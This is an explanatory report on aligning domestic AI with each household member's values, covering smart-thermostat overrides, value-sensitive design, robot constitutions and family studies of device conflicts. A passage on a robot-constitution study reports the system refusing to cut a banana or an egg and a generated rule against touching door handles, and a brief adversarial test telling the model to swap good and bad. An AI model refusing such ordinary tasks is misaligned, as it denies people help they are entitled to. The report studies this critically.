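# Value-sensitive design of domestic AI: can built-in goals fit the norms of each household member?

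## What is domestic AI, and what would it mean to align it with each household member?

Domestic AI is AI that takes on a social role in a household, such as doing chores, watching over people or keeping them company. Examples include thermostats, robot vacuum cleaners, cameras and voice assistants. Designers choose the aims of these systems, and the people who live with them may not share those aims, or may not share them equally. Value-sensitive design, a method begun in the 1990s, takes account of human values throughout the design of a technology, including the values of people who are affected by it but never use it. Applied to the home, the method raises the question of whether a system with built-in aims can suit everyone who lives there.

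A case from Deer Park, Texas, shows how a system can work as intended and still wrong somebody. According to AppleInsider's *Texas homes heat up as power companies alter smart thermostats*, a mother and her daughters turned the thermostat down at 2:30 one afternoon in June 2021 and took a nap. By the time they woke, the house had reached 78°F (about 26°C). They "woke up sweating", the father, Brandon English, said in a KSDK report, and he worried about the youngest, who was three months old, because infants dehydrate quickly. An alert on the mother's phone said the thermostat had been adjusted remotely for a three-hour "energy saving event". The thermostat had come with a home security package a few years earlier, and English only now learned that it was enrolled in an opt-in programme called Smart Savers Texas. He withdrew it once he knew the details, Government Technology reported.

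According to the fact-checking site PolitiFact, customers join through their thermostat's maker and allow EnergyHub, which runs the programme, to change the temperature by up to 4 degrees when electricity demand is high. In return, each such event enters them in a sweepstake for $5,000 towards their energy bills. If the change in Deer Park stayed within that limit, nothing malfunctioned. But the mother had chosen the temperature for a reason, and the system changed it while she slept and notified her afterwards.

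*Home Maintainer, Guardian or Companion* (Martens, Vanden Abeele and De Wolf, 2025) defines domestic AI as "AI systems designed to fulfil various social roles within a household context". Earlier classifications mostly grouped systems by technical capability, but this one groups them by three social roles. A home maintainer, such as a robot vacuum cleaner or an automated thermostat, does chores or helps with them. A guardian monitors people to care for or protect them, as a location-tracking app on a child's phone does. A companion, such as the voice assistant Alexa, takes part in conversation. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, are extending voice assistants from timers and shopping lists to bedtime stories and homework help. The roles match comfort, care and leisure, the main areas that smart homes address. The paper does not claim that the list is complete,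 and one device can shift between roles. For example, a voice assistant acts more like a guardian when a parent uses it to time a child's screen use.

Their paper is a commentary that compares developers' promises with published research and finds that, for each role, the research fully supports neither the promises nor the fears. They write that there is ample evidence both of homes where domestic AI had bad consequences and of homes where it did not, and that the difference depends mainly on how members adopt the system and negotiate over it. Because the device alone does not determine the outcome, they want researchers to ask how its embedded goals fit the household's values and norms, rather than whether the technology shifts control or makes a home more efficient. They close by advising anyone who evaluates such a system, whether a researcher, a policy maker or a practitioner who works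 with families, to ask how well it suits what *every* member of the family values, needs and expects.

This is a recommendation about what to study, and the paper does not establish that such a fit is achievable. In some passages the system should fit "the household", and in others it should fit every person in it. If four people in a home agree and one does not, a system could fit the household's norm without fitting the fifth person's.

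### Values, norms, needs, preferences and embedded goals

Everyday speech uses "value", "goal" and "norm" almost interchangeably, which can hide much of the difficulty of aligning a home system. *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* (Friedman, Kahn and Borning, 2006) defines a value as what "a person or group of people consider important in life", with examples including friendship, education, morning tea and nice manners. This definition covers both tastes and moral convictions, so the chapter has to distinguish moral values such as fairness, justice and human welfare from personal ones such as colour preferences in a user interface. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) adds "a focus on ethics and morality" to the definition. The older, wider definition is probably more useful for a home, because people who share a kitchen do argue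 over tea and manners.

A norm is an expectation, shared or personal, about how people or devices should behave in a given situation. A need is something a person requires to be well, whether or not they want it or know about it. A preference ranks one option above another at a particular moment and may change within the day. An embedded goal is an aim that a system pursues because of its design, whether or not any user chose it.

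A single thermostat setting can involve a value, a norm, a need, a preference and an embedded goal. In an invented example modelled on the Deer Park household, both parents value thrift and would happily use less electricity. Their norm is that whoever is at home with the baby decides on the temperature, and nobody else changes it without asking. The baby needs to avoid overheating but cannot say so. The mother prefers 74°F this afternoon, though she left the thermostat at 77 yesterday, when there was a breeze. The thermostat's embedded goal is to cut electricity demand at peak hours. If the energy programme raises the temperature by 4 degrees, it serves the value both parents hold but breaks their norm and goes against the mother's preference. Whether it threatens the baby's need depends on how hot the room gets. A designer who asked the parents only about their values would learn that they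 want to save energy and conclude that the thermostat suits them well.

Conversely, a voice assistant that overheard the mother complain of the heat and turned up the cooling would satisfy her preference but might break a norm she holds about what a device may listen to in a bedroom.

### Value-sensitive design and the people who never touch the device

In *Value Sensitive Design*, Friedman and Hendry (2019) trace the method to a 1992 paper in which Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn analysed human agency and responsible computer system design and called for evidence about people's moral psychology. Friedman introduced the name in a 1996 article in the magazine *Interactions*. In 1999 she and Kahn joined Alan Borning at the University of Washington, where the three founded a laboratory for the approach. The method combines conceptual, empirical and technical work in repeated rounds. Its best-known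 early projects, which included work on consent to cookies in a web browser and a simulation of urban growth for planners, lay outside the home. But the 2006 chapter already lists the home, along with the workplace, education and commerce, as a place where questions of value arise. A Google Scholar search for "value sensitive design" in October 2017 returned over 3,500 works.

For a shared home, the method's most useful idea is its distinction between direct and indirect stakeholders. Direct stakeholders interact with a system or its output, while indirect stakeholders are all the other people its use affects, whom designers often ignore. Friedman and colleagues give the example of computerised medical records, which designers often built for insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses with too little regard for patients' privacy. Homes have many indirect stakeholders too. The baby in Deer Park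 never touched the thermostat. Visiting grandparents and babysitters do not choose what the hallway camera records, and neighbours do not choose what the doorbell camera records as they walk past. One person can be both kinds of stakeholder, like a father who installs a camera to check on the house and is then recorded by it when he comes home. People who use a device may also have no control over it, as Friedman and colleagues note of assembly-line workers. For example, a teenager may talk to a smart speaker all day without having access to its settings. Since almost anybody could count as an indirect stakeholder, Friedman and colleagues advise designers to give priority to people whom a system affects strongly, or to large groups that it affects somewhat. Groups in a home are small, so priority there has to depend on how strongly the system affects people. For children or old people who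 cannot easily judge a system for themselves, Friedman and colleagues ask that representatives from the same group, or failing that advocates, speak on their behalf in the design process.

### Three kinds of conflict

With so many people to consider, conflicts are likely, and smart home research has a classification for them. *Dramatic Things* (Cila, Lupetti and colleagues, 2025) adopts it from earlier work on domestic lighting.

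In a resource conflict, two systems control the same thing in incompatible ways. For example, a security camera turns a light on and a smart television turns it off. Engineers have developed remedies such as software that checks the code of apps for clashing commands, or a ranking of apps that the user supplies.

A multi-user conflict arises when members of a household want different things from the same system. Some designs try to work out a compromise from each resident's habits and profile. Cila and colleagues report that researchers often consider such conflicts hard to resolve automatically, because the system would have to track each person and tell their intentions apart. They cite Retkowitz and Kulle, who argued in 2009 that in most real situations people would have to resolve them manually. That judgement predates assistants that can accept a long explanation in ordinary language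 of what each person wants.

An intra-user conflict occurs when one person's own goals clash, such as wanting a comfortable temperature and a low energy bill, or an ice cream now and a lower weight by summer. Technical researchers have studied this kind of conflict the least.

Cila and colleagues define a value conflict as a situation where one value can be realised in a particular context only at the expense of another. By that definition, a conflict between devices is often indirectly a conflict between values. They imagine automatic window shades on a very hot day. Closing the shades keeps glare off the television and helps keep the indoor temperature stable, but opening them gives the plants sunlight and shows passers-by that someone is home, which matters after a recent break-in on the street. A protocol can determine which command the shades follow, but someone still has to decide whether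 watching a film without glare matters more than deterring burglars, and the person watching the film may not be the one worried about the break-in.

Deer Park does not fit fully under any of the three headings. It was a resource conflict in that two commands competed for one thermostat, but one of them came from a programme outside the house. The survey by Friedman and colleagues lists a wider range of tensions, which can arise within a person, between people, between individuals and groups, and among institutions. That range can include a conflict between a mother's needs and those of an electricity supply. The outside interest was also a serious one, because the programme asks many homes to give up a little comfort when demand for power is highest, and those who benefit from a stable supply are indirect stakeholders too.

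### What "aligned" could mean

Martens and colleagues ask how domestic AI aligns with all family members but leave open what would count as success. At least three answers are possible. This report introduces the following working distinctions for its later argument, and none of the works above uses them.

A system might be aligned if it fits the *account holder*, the person who accepted the terms and holds the password. A sign-up screen can establish roughly this much. The Deer Park thermostat formally meets this standard because the programme was opt-in, although English's surprise suggests that the consent meant little. The standard does not take the baby into account.

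A system might instead fit the *household as a group*. This requires a way to combine several people's wishes into one decision, such as a vote, an average or an agreement, and any of these can leave somebody worse off. For example, a thermostat set by majority vote can fit the household as a group even if four people who like a cool living room outvote a fifth, who is always cold, every winter evening.

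The most demanding answer is that the system must fit *each member*, which has a strong and a weak reading. On the strong reading, the system meets everyone's preferences. This is sometimes possible where people can divide up a home, with separate headphones or separately heated bedrooms. It is impossible in a shared living room if one person wants 19°C and another wants 23°C, because no setting gives both what they want, and 21°C gives it to neither. The strong reading can fail even for somebody who lives alone, because one person's preferences can conflict with each other (intra-user conflicts). It also gives weight to preferences that perhaps deserve none, such as a jealous partner's wish to know where everybody is at all hours.

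On the weak reading, the system overrides nobody's norms without a reason that the person could contest. To contest a setting, a member must be able to find out that the override happened and why, object to it, and get it changed if the objection is good. The weak reading refers to norms because a thwarted preference, such as wanting a cooler room, is often no more than a disappointment. A mother who set the temperature for her baby and finds that a company reset it while she slept has a complaint. The thermostat did badly by this standard. There was a respectable reason for the change, but she learned of it only after she woke up, and the remedy the family found was to leave the programme altogether. A message before the nap, with a simple way to decline, would have mostly met the standard.

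The weak reading seems more promising because it does not require the impossible, but it also has problems. Friedman and colleagues found one when they tested a redesigned web browser: people who face too many requests for consent may grow numb to them and start to accept or decline without thinking. A thermostat that explained every half-degree change would probably have the same effect. A right to object also does little for a household member who is afraid to exercise it. A baby holds no norms and cannot contest anything, so someone else, in practice a parent, has to speak for her. If her parents disagree about how warm the nursery should be, the weak reading does not settle which parent speaks for her.

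## How do values get built into a household system?

To contest a setting, a member of a household must first find out who chose it, and usually several people have chosen parts of it at different times. In Deer Park, someone at the energy programme decided that thermostats should respond to peaks in demand, someone set the 4-degree limit, and someone accepted the terms that enrolled the house, all without having to consider a sleeping baby. Choices like these enter a household system by several routes, some of which make them easier for residents to notice and undo than others.

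### The quantity the system optimises

An automated system needs something measurable to increase or reduce. Take a thermostat that trades comfort against savings, with invented numbers. On a winter day, each degree below the resident's preferred temperature saves *s* = 50 cents. The software counts the discomfort of being *d* degrees too cold as *w* × *d*², so that discomfort grows faster than the gap. It then looks for the *d* that minimises

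*wd*² − *sd*,

which is *d* = *s* / 2*w*. If *w* is 0.25, the house runs 1°C below the preferred temperature, and if *w* is 0.125, it runs 2°C below. No measurement of the room can supply *w*, because it expresses how much money a degree of comfort is worth. A programmer who picks the lower figure has decided that the household is thrifty. The formula also has room for only one preferred temperature, so one person's preference, or some mixture, has to fill it.

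A measure of success can leave out work that the system creates. Martens and colleagues point out that a robot vacuum cleaner or lawnmower runs well only if somebody first clears obstacles from the floor or garden, and that these "enabling chores" often reinforce the traditional division of labour between men and women. If a maker judges its vacuum by the floor area it covers per charge, it does not count the 15 minutes a mother spends picking up toys beforehand.

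Designers could optimise for something other than efficiency. In *Visions, Values, and Videos*, Nilsson, Fischer and colleagues (2020) cite Bill Gaver's warning that technology moving from the office into the home may bring workplace values such as productivity with it. They made two cartoon videos about getting dinner on the table, one set in a home that serves convenience and the other in a home that serves an active and sociable life. Both homes track what is in the fridge. In the first, Paul's fridge reorders whatever runs out, a drone delivers it, and a robot cooks while he watches television. In the second, an app suggests seasonal local ingredients to Paula, who cycles to a collection point, leaves food she will not use at a food bank, scans her shopping by hand and cooks for herself. The researchers showed both videos to 28 people in six focus groups and sorted the participants' reasoning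 under convenience, trust, privacy and choice.

### Defaults and thresholds

Defaults matter most in homes where nobody opens the settings. If a fridge like Paul's reorders by default, the family keeps buying what it bought before, and a daughter who has just given up meat has to object every week or have someone change the list.

Thresholds work similarly. A security camera sends an alert when movement exceeds a set level. If that level is low, a parent is alerted every time a teenager fetches a glass of water at night, but if it is high, the camera may miss a careful burglar. Whoever sets the level has weighed privacy against safety, probably without thinking of it that way. Another weakness of a flat limit, such as the 4 degrees in the Deer Park programme, is that it applies equally to a house with an infant and an empty one.

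### Accounts and roles

Before automation, anybody who could reach the vacuum cleaner or the heating dial could decide when to use it. Martens and colleagues describe how these decisions pass to whoever has access to the system's settings, who may be another member of the household, a landlord or a service provider. An account with one owner and several guests builds in an assumption about how families are organised, which may be wrong for two sisters who share a flat and its bills.

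Claims that an assistant or robot supports several users need a closer look, because products with the same number of user profiles can differ in what they let each person do. A second adult may have a profile but be unable to change the first adult's settings, and the owner may be able to delete that profile. Voice recognition may correctly identify who is speaking, but the maker also has to decide what a stranger's voice can do. If the system keeps a shared memory of conversations, one member may or may not be able to see and delete what another has told it about her. If a company employee can steer a household robot remotely, the maker has to decide whether anyone in the room can refuse or only the account holder.

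### Sensors, speech recognition and training data

If a thermostat's software treats the temperature in the hallway as the temperature of the whole home, it serves a person in a draughty back bedroom less well than one who sits near the hall. Speech recognition can also unintentionally serve some household members less well than others. A grandmother whose accent the assistant often mishears has less control over the lights than her grandson does, and neither of them can correct this in the settings.

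Learning adds a further bias. A thermostat that learns a schedule from dial adjustments gets no data from someone who puts on a jumper instead, so the most accommodating member of the household may have the least influence on the schedule.

Language models do much of their learning before the product reaches the home. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes one common way to tune a model. People who don't know the household choose between pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the first model to score well on those predictions.

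The Google DeepMind team also built a large set of test situations for models that plan a robot's actions. Some came from photographs of homes and offices, and others from the records of about 100 American hospital emergency departments. In each situation, a model has to judge whether an instruction is undesirable. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that desirability is subjective and can vary between individuals, and they had people vote on the correct label. Voting is reasonable for obvious dangers, such as swinging a chainsaw at the dinner table, but when families reasonably differ, for example on whether a robot may tidy a child's desk, it means the minority's view is marked as wrong.

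### Written rules for robots

Developers can also write rules of safe behaviour in ordinary language and place them at the start of the model's prompt. Sermanet and colleagues call such a set of rules a robot constitution, and they generated most of theirs automatically. They began with a harmless image from a video of everyday tasks and asked a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input, to propose a dangerous change, such as adding a small child next to the robot. After an image generator made the change, the VLM wrote possible instructions for the new scene, some desirable and some not, along with rules that would exclude the undesirable ones.

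This produced far too many rules, so a merging procedure added a rule to the constitution only if it was not already covered and caused no ethical conflict. In a further procedure, a language model invented a case in which following a rule would go wrong, amended the rule to handle it, and repeated the process. Given Isaac Asimov's law that a robot may not injure a human being, the model invented a robot that refuses to perform life-saving surgery, and added an amendment about minimising harm.

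With the best constitution, the model agreed with the human labels 84.3% of the time, but this figure averages a test under ordinary conditions with one in which the researchers told the model to swap its notions of good and bad, to see whether the written rules would hold. Under ordinary conditions, the model scored 87.7% with that constitution and 83.6% with none. That modest gain is uncertain because the model without a constitution had to answer a vaguer question, which Sermanet and colleagues admit put it at a disadvantage. With only the words "Do no harm" as its constitution, the model scored 86.3%, so most of the good judgement probably came from the underlying model. That model was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google has since replaced, and newer models may score differently.

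In a live demonstration, the system objected to cutting a banana because it classed it as fragile, and to cutting an egg because it classed it as a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues consider the first objection a lapse of common sense, but they do not count the second as a failure because people disagree about using animals for food. Another generated rule told the robot to avoid "touching door handles without adult supervision", which would severely limit a robot in most houses but might suit a clinic. Sermanet and colleagues conclude that no set of rules fits every environment, and want people to review and edit a constitution for each one, according to the cultural values of the group concerned.

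A family could do this, which is an advantage over a number such as *w* that residents never see. But the highest-scoring constitution has almost 300,000 characters, too long to expect a family to read. One with 12,545 characters scored nearly as well, at 82.3% on the combined measure.

Editing for a group also does not settle conflicts between its members. One of the generated constitutions requires the robot to follow instructions carefully, respect the privacy and property of others, and obtain consent before acting. Suppose a father tells the robot to clear his daughter's desk while she is at school. Under the first rule the robot should clear the desk, under the second it should not, and the third does not specify whose consent it needs. Since the benchmark gives each instruction a single label, a perfect score would not show that a robot could handle such a conflict.

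### The maker's interest

A maker also has to earn money. Martens and colleagues cite scholars who argue that smart appliances no longer serve the household's interests and instead bring "digital capitalist logics into domestic practices and spaces". The maker's commercial interest usually enters the system by one of the routes above. It can determine which shop the fridge orders from, or whether the vacuum cleaner is allowed by default to send the company a map of the house.

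The interests of maker and resident often coincide, since people stop using an assistant that annoys them. Their interests diverge where the household cannot easily tell what the product does for the company. Nilsson and colleagues quote an older warning that if users' values do not dominate a technology's design, other people's values will, and those people often have an interest in exploiting or controlling the users.

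### Intended, embodied and realised values

A product can disappoint a household because of what its designers wanted, what they built, or what people did with it. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel separates these possibilities. *Intended* values are the ones designers aim for. A product *embodies* a value if it tends to promote that value when used properly, and does so because it was designed to. *Realised* values are the ones its use actually brings about.

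A sea dike embodies safety because engineers built it to prevent floods and it does. A badly made pacemaker does not embody well-being, because it fails to support well-being as its designers intended. A bread knife does not embody killing, even if somebody kills with it, because nobody designed it for that.

The distinction helps explain the Deer Park case. The system embodied the value its designers intended, so the family could not have solved the problem by using the thermostat better. Van de Poel counts the rules people follow as part of an AI system, along with its devices and software, and argues that redesigning one component may be enough to embed a new value. For Deer Park, that component could have been the programme's terms.

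The definition is harder to accept when a system regularly causes harm that nobody intended. Van de Poel's example is a recommender system that traps people among opinions like their own. On his account, the system does not embody that harm because nobody designed it to cause it. He adds that designers who learn of a recurring harm then have a duty to redesign the product. A household harmed in this way will probably care more about that duty than about whether the system embodies the harm.

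Systems that learn need closer monitoring because they can drift from a value their designers successfully built in. Van de Poel argues in *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences* that the capacity to learn makes AI systems more prone to unintended effects and harder to control. For example, a thermostat might start with an energy-saving schedule, learn from one resident who turns it up every evening, and end up using more energy than the manual dial it replaced.

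### The washing machine as a test

The history of the washing machine is a good test of the distinction, because the results were less simple than the promise. A 1920 article in the *Ladies' Home Journal* claimed that household appliances could save a family of four 18.5 hours of housework a week. Cowan (1976), in *The "Industrial Revolution" in the Home*, studied how such appliances changed the work of middle-class American women, partly through articles and advertisements in women's magazines. She found that the machines of the 1920s removed much of the drudgery of washday but did not drastically reduce the time it took, because somebody still had to start and stop the machine, add soap and put the clothes through the wringer. In a footnote, she doubts that the machine even saved much effort, since it did not eliminate the hardest part, hauling and lifting wet washing.

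Later machines washed and spun clothes automatically, but the time spent on laundry did not fall. According to Invention & Technology's *Less Work For Mother?*, laundry took an average of 5.8 hours a week in 1925 and 6.2 in 1964. By the 1980s the average housewife was washing roughly ten times as much laundry by weight as her mother had. Men had given up detachable collars and cuffs, so the whole shirt needed washing. Housewives changed two sheets a week instead of one, and teenagers changed their underwear daily instead of at weekends. Families had also stopped paying laundresses and commercial laundries, because a housewife's time cost them nothing.

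In van de Poel's terms, the makers of washing machines intended to save labour, and the machines embodied that value by reducing the work per load. The value realised in use was cleaner clothes for about the same hours of work. Families decided how many loads to wash, so no improvement to the machine could have guaranteed the promised free time. A company that advertises the minutes its robot saves on each task could make the same mistake.

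The machines also changed who did the work. According to a University of Pennsylvania summary of Cowan's later book, household devices mainly replaced work that men, children and servants had done. Daminger's *Housewives rescued from washing-day drudgery* cites Cowan's comparison that a housewife in 1950 produced alone what a housewife a century earlier had needed at least three staff to produce. A device can therefore reduce the total work in a home and still leave one member with as much as before.

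The claim that appliances saved no time is disputed. *Less Work For Mother?* puts housework at 50 to 60 hours a week for full-time housewives throughout the period, and at 35 for employed women. In *'Fridges and washing machines liberated women'* (2009), a University of Montreal news release, the researcher Cardia says chores took 58 hours a week in 1900 and 18 in 1975. She thinks running water mattered most. A quarter of American households had it in 1890 and 83% had it in 1950. The figures may differ partly because the two sources count different tasks. *Less Work For Mother?* includes shopping and driving children about, and it notes that the early surveys were small and disagreed on whether a trip to the playground was work. The evidence that standards rose is stronger than the evidence that higher standards used up all the time saved.

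### How practitioners describe their own work

For *From Rights to Rites*, Vishwarupe, Fléchais and colleagues (2026) interviewed 33 practitioners at Amazon Alexa, Google Nest and Microsoft Azure IoT, a platform for connected devices. Nineteen were designers or user researchers, ten were developers or AI engineers, and four worked in product management or research. The interviews averaged 65 minutes and took place between February and April 2025, mostly in person at company offices in India and the UK. The researchers asked about specific events, such as launches, complaints and situations that had felt ethically uncomfortable.

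They used these accounts to develop a theory of "expectations management", a cyclical process in which practitioners balance "rights" against "rites". Rights here are the company's policies and its legal and safety obligations, not residents' entitlements. Rites are a household's culturally specific norms of care, privacy, hierarchy and respect.

*Shaping* comes before release, when a team sets defaults, tone of voice, the limits on what the system may do unasked, and the wording of notices. One participant described softening a recording announcement that policy required so that it would not interrupt conversation, saying "ethics should still feel polite". This is considerate, but a softer announcement is also easier for a visitor to miss.

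*Calibrating* begins once people use the product. Teams look for hesitation, silence or declining use, and judge whether these signs reflect ordinary friction or a breach of the household's norms. They then adjust timing, disclosure or the system's freedom to act. *Repairing* follows a breach. Participants distinguished fixing a fault from admitting that the product had crossed a line, and one called the admission "the real work". Teams use what they learn from a repair in the next round of shaping. Van de Poel's account similarly holds that designers should revise a product when its realised values turn out badly.

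Vishwarupe and colleagues found four tensions that recur throughout the cycle, which practitioners manage case by case and do not expect to resolve permanently.

| Tension | What can go wrong | Usual strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Automation and autonomy | Convenience wears away the household's sense of control | Delegate within limits, keep actions reversible, ask for explicit permission |
| Helpfulness and intrusiveness | The same act counts as care in one setting and interference in another | Adjust tone and timing, and offer a dignified way to refuse |
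| Personalisation and predictability | A system that learns can feel like surveillance | Ask for consent in stages, and limit learning in sensitive areas |
| Transparency and obscurity | Full disclosure overwhelms people, and silence can seem deceptive | Show small constant cues, and explain on request |

These strategies are sensible, but they rely on someone to give permission, consent or refuse, and they do not specify which member of the household that is. If the account holder consents in stages to an assistant that learns everyone's routines, the assistant still learns the routines of a lodger who was never asked.

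The signals that teams rely on can also miss some household members. The study lists support complaints, incident reviews, usage data and user research as ways practitioners discover problems. A member without an account is less likely to complain to the company, and if she stops speaking near the microphone, the usage data may show only that the rest of the family is content.

The researchers recruited through professional networks and participants' referrals, which tends to bring in people who know each other and perhaps think alike. The participants worked mainly on products for India and the UK, at large companies with established compliance departments, so smaller makers may behave differently. Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that how practitioners explain their decisions in interviews is different from what households experience. The interviews show that some designers at these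 firms recognise the conflicts, but nobody measured whether the strategies made any home better.

### What households change after they buy

The opposing view is that design determines less than this suggests, because people adapt technology once they have it at home. Some scholars object to the idea of embedding values because it treats a value as a fixed thing that a designer can insert. They argue that values develop through the interaction between people and technology during use.

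Martens and colleagues report some evidence for this. In some households, a new device interested members in a chore they had previously avoided, and they took it over. Some people changed the gender they gave their robot vacuum cleaner, for instance by renaming it, after discussing whose job the cleaning was. In many of the homes in a 2023 study by Aagaard, everyone who wanted control over the system had it. That finding is encouraging, but it depends on who wanted control, since a person who assumes that the heating app belongs to her husband may never ask for the password.

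Household adaptation explains why the same robot causes a quarrel in one home and a fairer division of chores in the next. It also explains most of the washing machine's history, since households began changing their sheets more often without any engineer deciding that they should. Design explains what happens in many homes at once when nobody intervenes, such as a rise in temperature in every enrolled house on the same afternoon. It also limits what families can change. They can rename a robot, move it to another floor or leave it in a cupboard, but they cannot change a software weighting they do not know about. And unlike the maker of a 1920s washing machine, the maker of a connected device can change it by remote update after the family has worked out how to live with it.

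## Where do built-in goals clash with what members want, and whose settings win?

Many of the conflicts that researchers find in homes concern visible settings, such as a temperature or a bedtime schedule, and the person who dislikes a setting often knows which relative chose it. Household members cannot argue over a software weighting they don't know about. In *You Can't Just Automate It*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 families in Taiwan to learn how they use energy at home and what they consider a good family life. They recorded many conflicts over visible settings, and the interviews show in some detail who gives way when two people want different things from one device.

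The 46 participants were 23 parents and 23 children aged 7 to 12. The fieldwork took two years, but each family took part in only one home session, lasting two and a half to three hours. Each family first showed the researchers around the home. Parents then drew floor plans marking the devices, and children drew the devices they used. The researchers interviewed parents and children individually, so a child could describe a rule without a parent answering for her. Parents and children then worked together to reconstruct a real disagreement on a storyboard and design a technology that might have helped.

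The study included 15 mothers and 8 fathers, and both parents took part in only two families, so much of the evidence about husbands comes from their wives. For example, Hong and colleagues report that ten fathers used automatic air-conditioning schedules in their children's bedrooms, though only eight took part. Some families also applied the word "smart" to water heaters and lamps that do not connect to anything, and the researchers kept these in the study. This is useful because a disagreement over an ordinary appliance shows what a couple argued about before any automation arrived.

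### One water heater, two temperatures

Brandon Smith (all names are pseudonyms), an engineer who enjoys smart-home technology, capped his family's gas water heater at 42°C. The heater is on the balcony, some distance from the bathrooms, and the water loses heat in the pipes. Even so, if he set it much hotter, he would have to add cold water in the shower, which he considered wasteful.

His wife, Ashley, grew up in a home where nobody lowered the heater's maximum, and water at 42°C feels cold to her. In winter she raised it to 50°C. When Brandon next showered, he found the water too hot and turned the heater back down. Ashley sometimes discovered this only after undressing. "He does not respect the temperature I want," she told the researchers. Eventually she gave in and got used to adjusting the heater before each shower.

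Both of them could change the heater, but 42°C had become the default, so Ashley had to do something every time she wanted an exception. The cap also restricts her more than her setting restricts him, because Brandon can mix in cold water when the maximum is 50°C, but Ashley cannot have the shower she likes when it is 42°C. Brandon is right that hotter water loses more heat on its way through the pipes, but Hong and colleagues give no figure for how much gas this would use, and the couple do not seem to have had one either.

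Automation could make this arrangement more unequal. If an app restored the 42°C cap every night, Ashley would have to undo it every day, while Brandon would have to act only once.

### Air conditioning for a child who is still awake

Brandon also bought smart remote controls for the air conditioners, linked them to an app on his phone, and set a schedule for the bedroom of the couple's daughter, Emma. The schedule didn't work because Emma fell asleep at different times each night, so Ashley waited until Emma was asleep and then turned on the automatic shut-off by hand. She often forgot, and the next morning Brandon would find the air conditioner still running and remind her through the messaging app LINE.

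The schedule used a set time to indicate that a child was asleep. When the child fell asleep earlier or later, Ashley had to notice. Automation had given her a new task at bedtime, and when she missed it, the failure seemed to be her fault rather than a flaw in the schedule.

A sensor that detected sleep might solve Emma's problem, but it would not help Charlotte, a girl in the Wilson family. According to her mother, Jessica, Charlotte notices within five minutes that the air conditioning has gone off and starts to cry. Even a system that correctly detected she was asleep could do the wrong thing, because the goal of switching off overnight conflicts with what she needs to sleep. Jessica adjusted the air conditioning according to when Charlotte woke.

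Schedules can also fail because of a visitor. Isabella Martin and her parents run their air conditioning on schedules, but her visiting grandmother, who does not speak English and prefers physical switches, turns it off by hand. It then cannot start automatically, and the family sometimes finds out only when the room is hot. The system depended on everyone leaving the switch alone, a norm a guest would have no reason to know.

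### The assistant that understands the son best

In the Lee family, the father, Kevin, introduced many of the smart devices. His eight-year-old son, Henry, explored them on Kevin's phone and became the one the others asked when a device did not respond. The family's Google Home voice assistant added to his influence. Henry told the researchers that it understood him first, then his sister, then his father, and his mother last. His mother, Megan, confirmed that when it did not respond to her, she asked Henry to give the command.

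Hong and colleagues did not test the assistant, so the ranking is the family's own and its cause is uncertain. The family had set up only two voices, which may explain part of it. Henry's sister, Abigail, noticed that the assistant could fail to respond to people who spoke too quickly or were hoarse. In *When Smart Technologies Enter Household Practices* (Aagaard, 2022), some Danish participants said that assistants had more trouble with women's voices than with men's. But the Lees ranked a daughter above her father, so a bias against female voices cannot fully explain their ranking. One of the Danish couples suggested that their assistant had learned the husband's voice because he used it more. If so, a small initial difference could grow, as people whose speech the assistant fails to recognize give up and others keep using it.

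In the Lee family, Megan depended on an eight-year-old to turn off a light, though nobody had decided that she should. In the Thomas family, by contrast, the father, Tyler, sometimes disabled the wall control connected to the smart lights so that his wife could not turn them on by voice in the morning. She thought the assistant was broken and operated the light herself.

This case is worse than the water heater on the weak reading of alignment, which requires that people can find out about an override and contest it. Ashley knew who had lowered the temperature and could complain to him, but Tyler's wife did not know that anyone had overridden her, so she could complain only about what seemed to be a faulty device.

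### Who configures, who adjusts and who reminds

Across the 21 families, fathers more often configured the technology, while mothers more often adjusted it to changing conditions and did most of the reminding. Heather Moore, for example, had to use her husband's phone to change the air-conditioning schedule. She said he had introduced most of the devices, "so he is in control, and I just use them."

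The adjustments could be very precise. Samantha Jones's husband liked the air conditioning at 22 or 23°C, which was sometimes freezing for the children. She checked on them before bed and raised the temperature to about 26°C if they were wrapped tightly in their blankets. Melissa Lopez has one son who gets hot easily and another who gets cold. She kept the room from getting too cold, gave one a thin blanket and the other a thick one, and let the son who gets hot point a fan at himself. Once he was asleep, she turned the fan down and aimed it at the floor.

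Melissa's solution gives two people in one room different conditions, which no single temperature setting can do. It also depends on her knowing how each boy sleeps. A record of the air conditioner's settings would show a steady temperature but none of the work she does.

Household rules were mostly reminders. Nicole Clark laughed when the researchers asked how her family discussed energy use, and said they would never hold a meeting about it. Instead, they told one another to turn off a light or finish a shower. Melissa said that reminding children happened "all day, every day", and Ashley found her own nagging annoying. Fathers introduced automation partly to end this repetition. "The best way is no communication," said Tyler, who wanted devices to trigger one another without negotiation. This would spare his family some nagging, but also remove his wife's chances to object.

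Children had the least control over settings, but they held adults to the family's rules. Mia Clark asked her mother to turn off the air conditioner, and when she came home and found it running, she told her, "You are wasteful too!" In the Hall family, Amanda told her son Ethan that anyone who did something wrong would be told so, whatever their age, and Ethan later began reminding her about the lights. Noah Jones joined his mother in an experiment to show his father that setting the air conditioner too low only made it keep running.

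One of these interventions also concerned safety. Mia's father left a cast-iron pan drying over a low flame and forgot about it, and the stove burned all night. Mia noticed the flame the next morning as the family was about to leave the house. After that, she and her mother supervised him when he dried the pan. A system that accepted instructions and reports only from the adults in that home would have excluded Mia, who noticed the danger.

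### Thrift as a shared good, comfort as a contested one

Hong and colleagues distinguish two ways something can be good for a family. A *collective good*, an idea they take from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau, is a value the members can broadly unite around. *Plural and contestable goods* are legitimate positions that remain unsettled within the family. The second idea draws on the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who treats legitimate disagreement as a lasting feature of collective life, and on Carl DiSalvo, who argues for designs that keep conflicts of interest visible.

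Thrift came closest to a collective good. All the families mentioned not wasting energy, and 18 of the parents described thrift as a virtue passed down through generations. Saving money was only a small part of it, since many considered electricity and water cheap. David Davis once left LED lights on for long periods and found it made little difference to the bill. Parents distinguished normal use, which benefits somebody, from waste, such as cooling an empty room.

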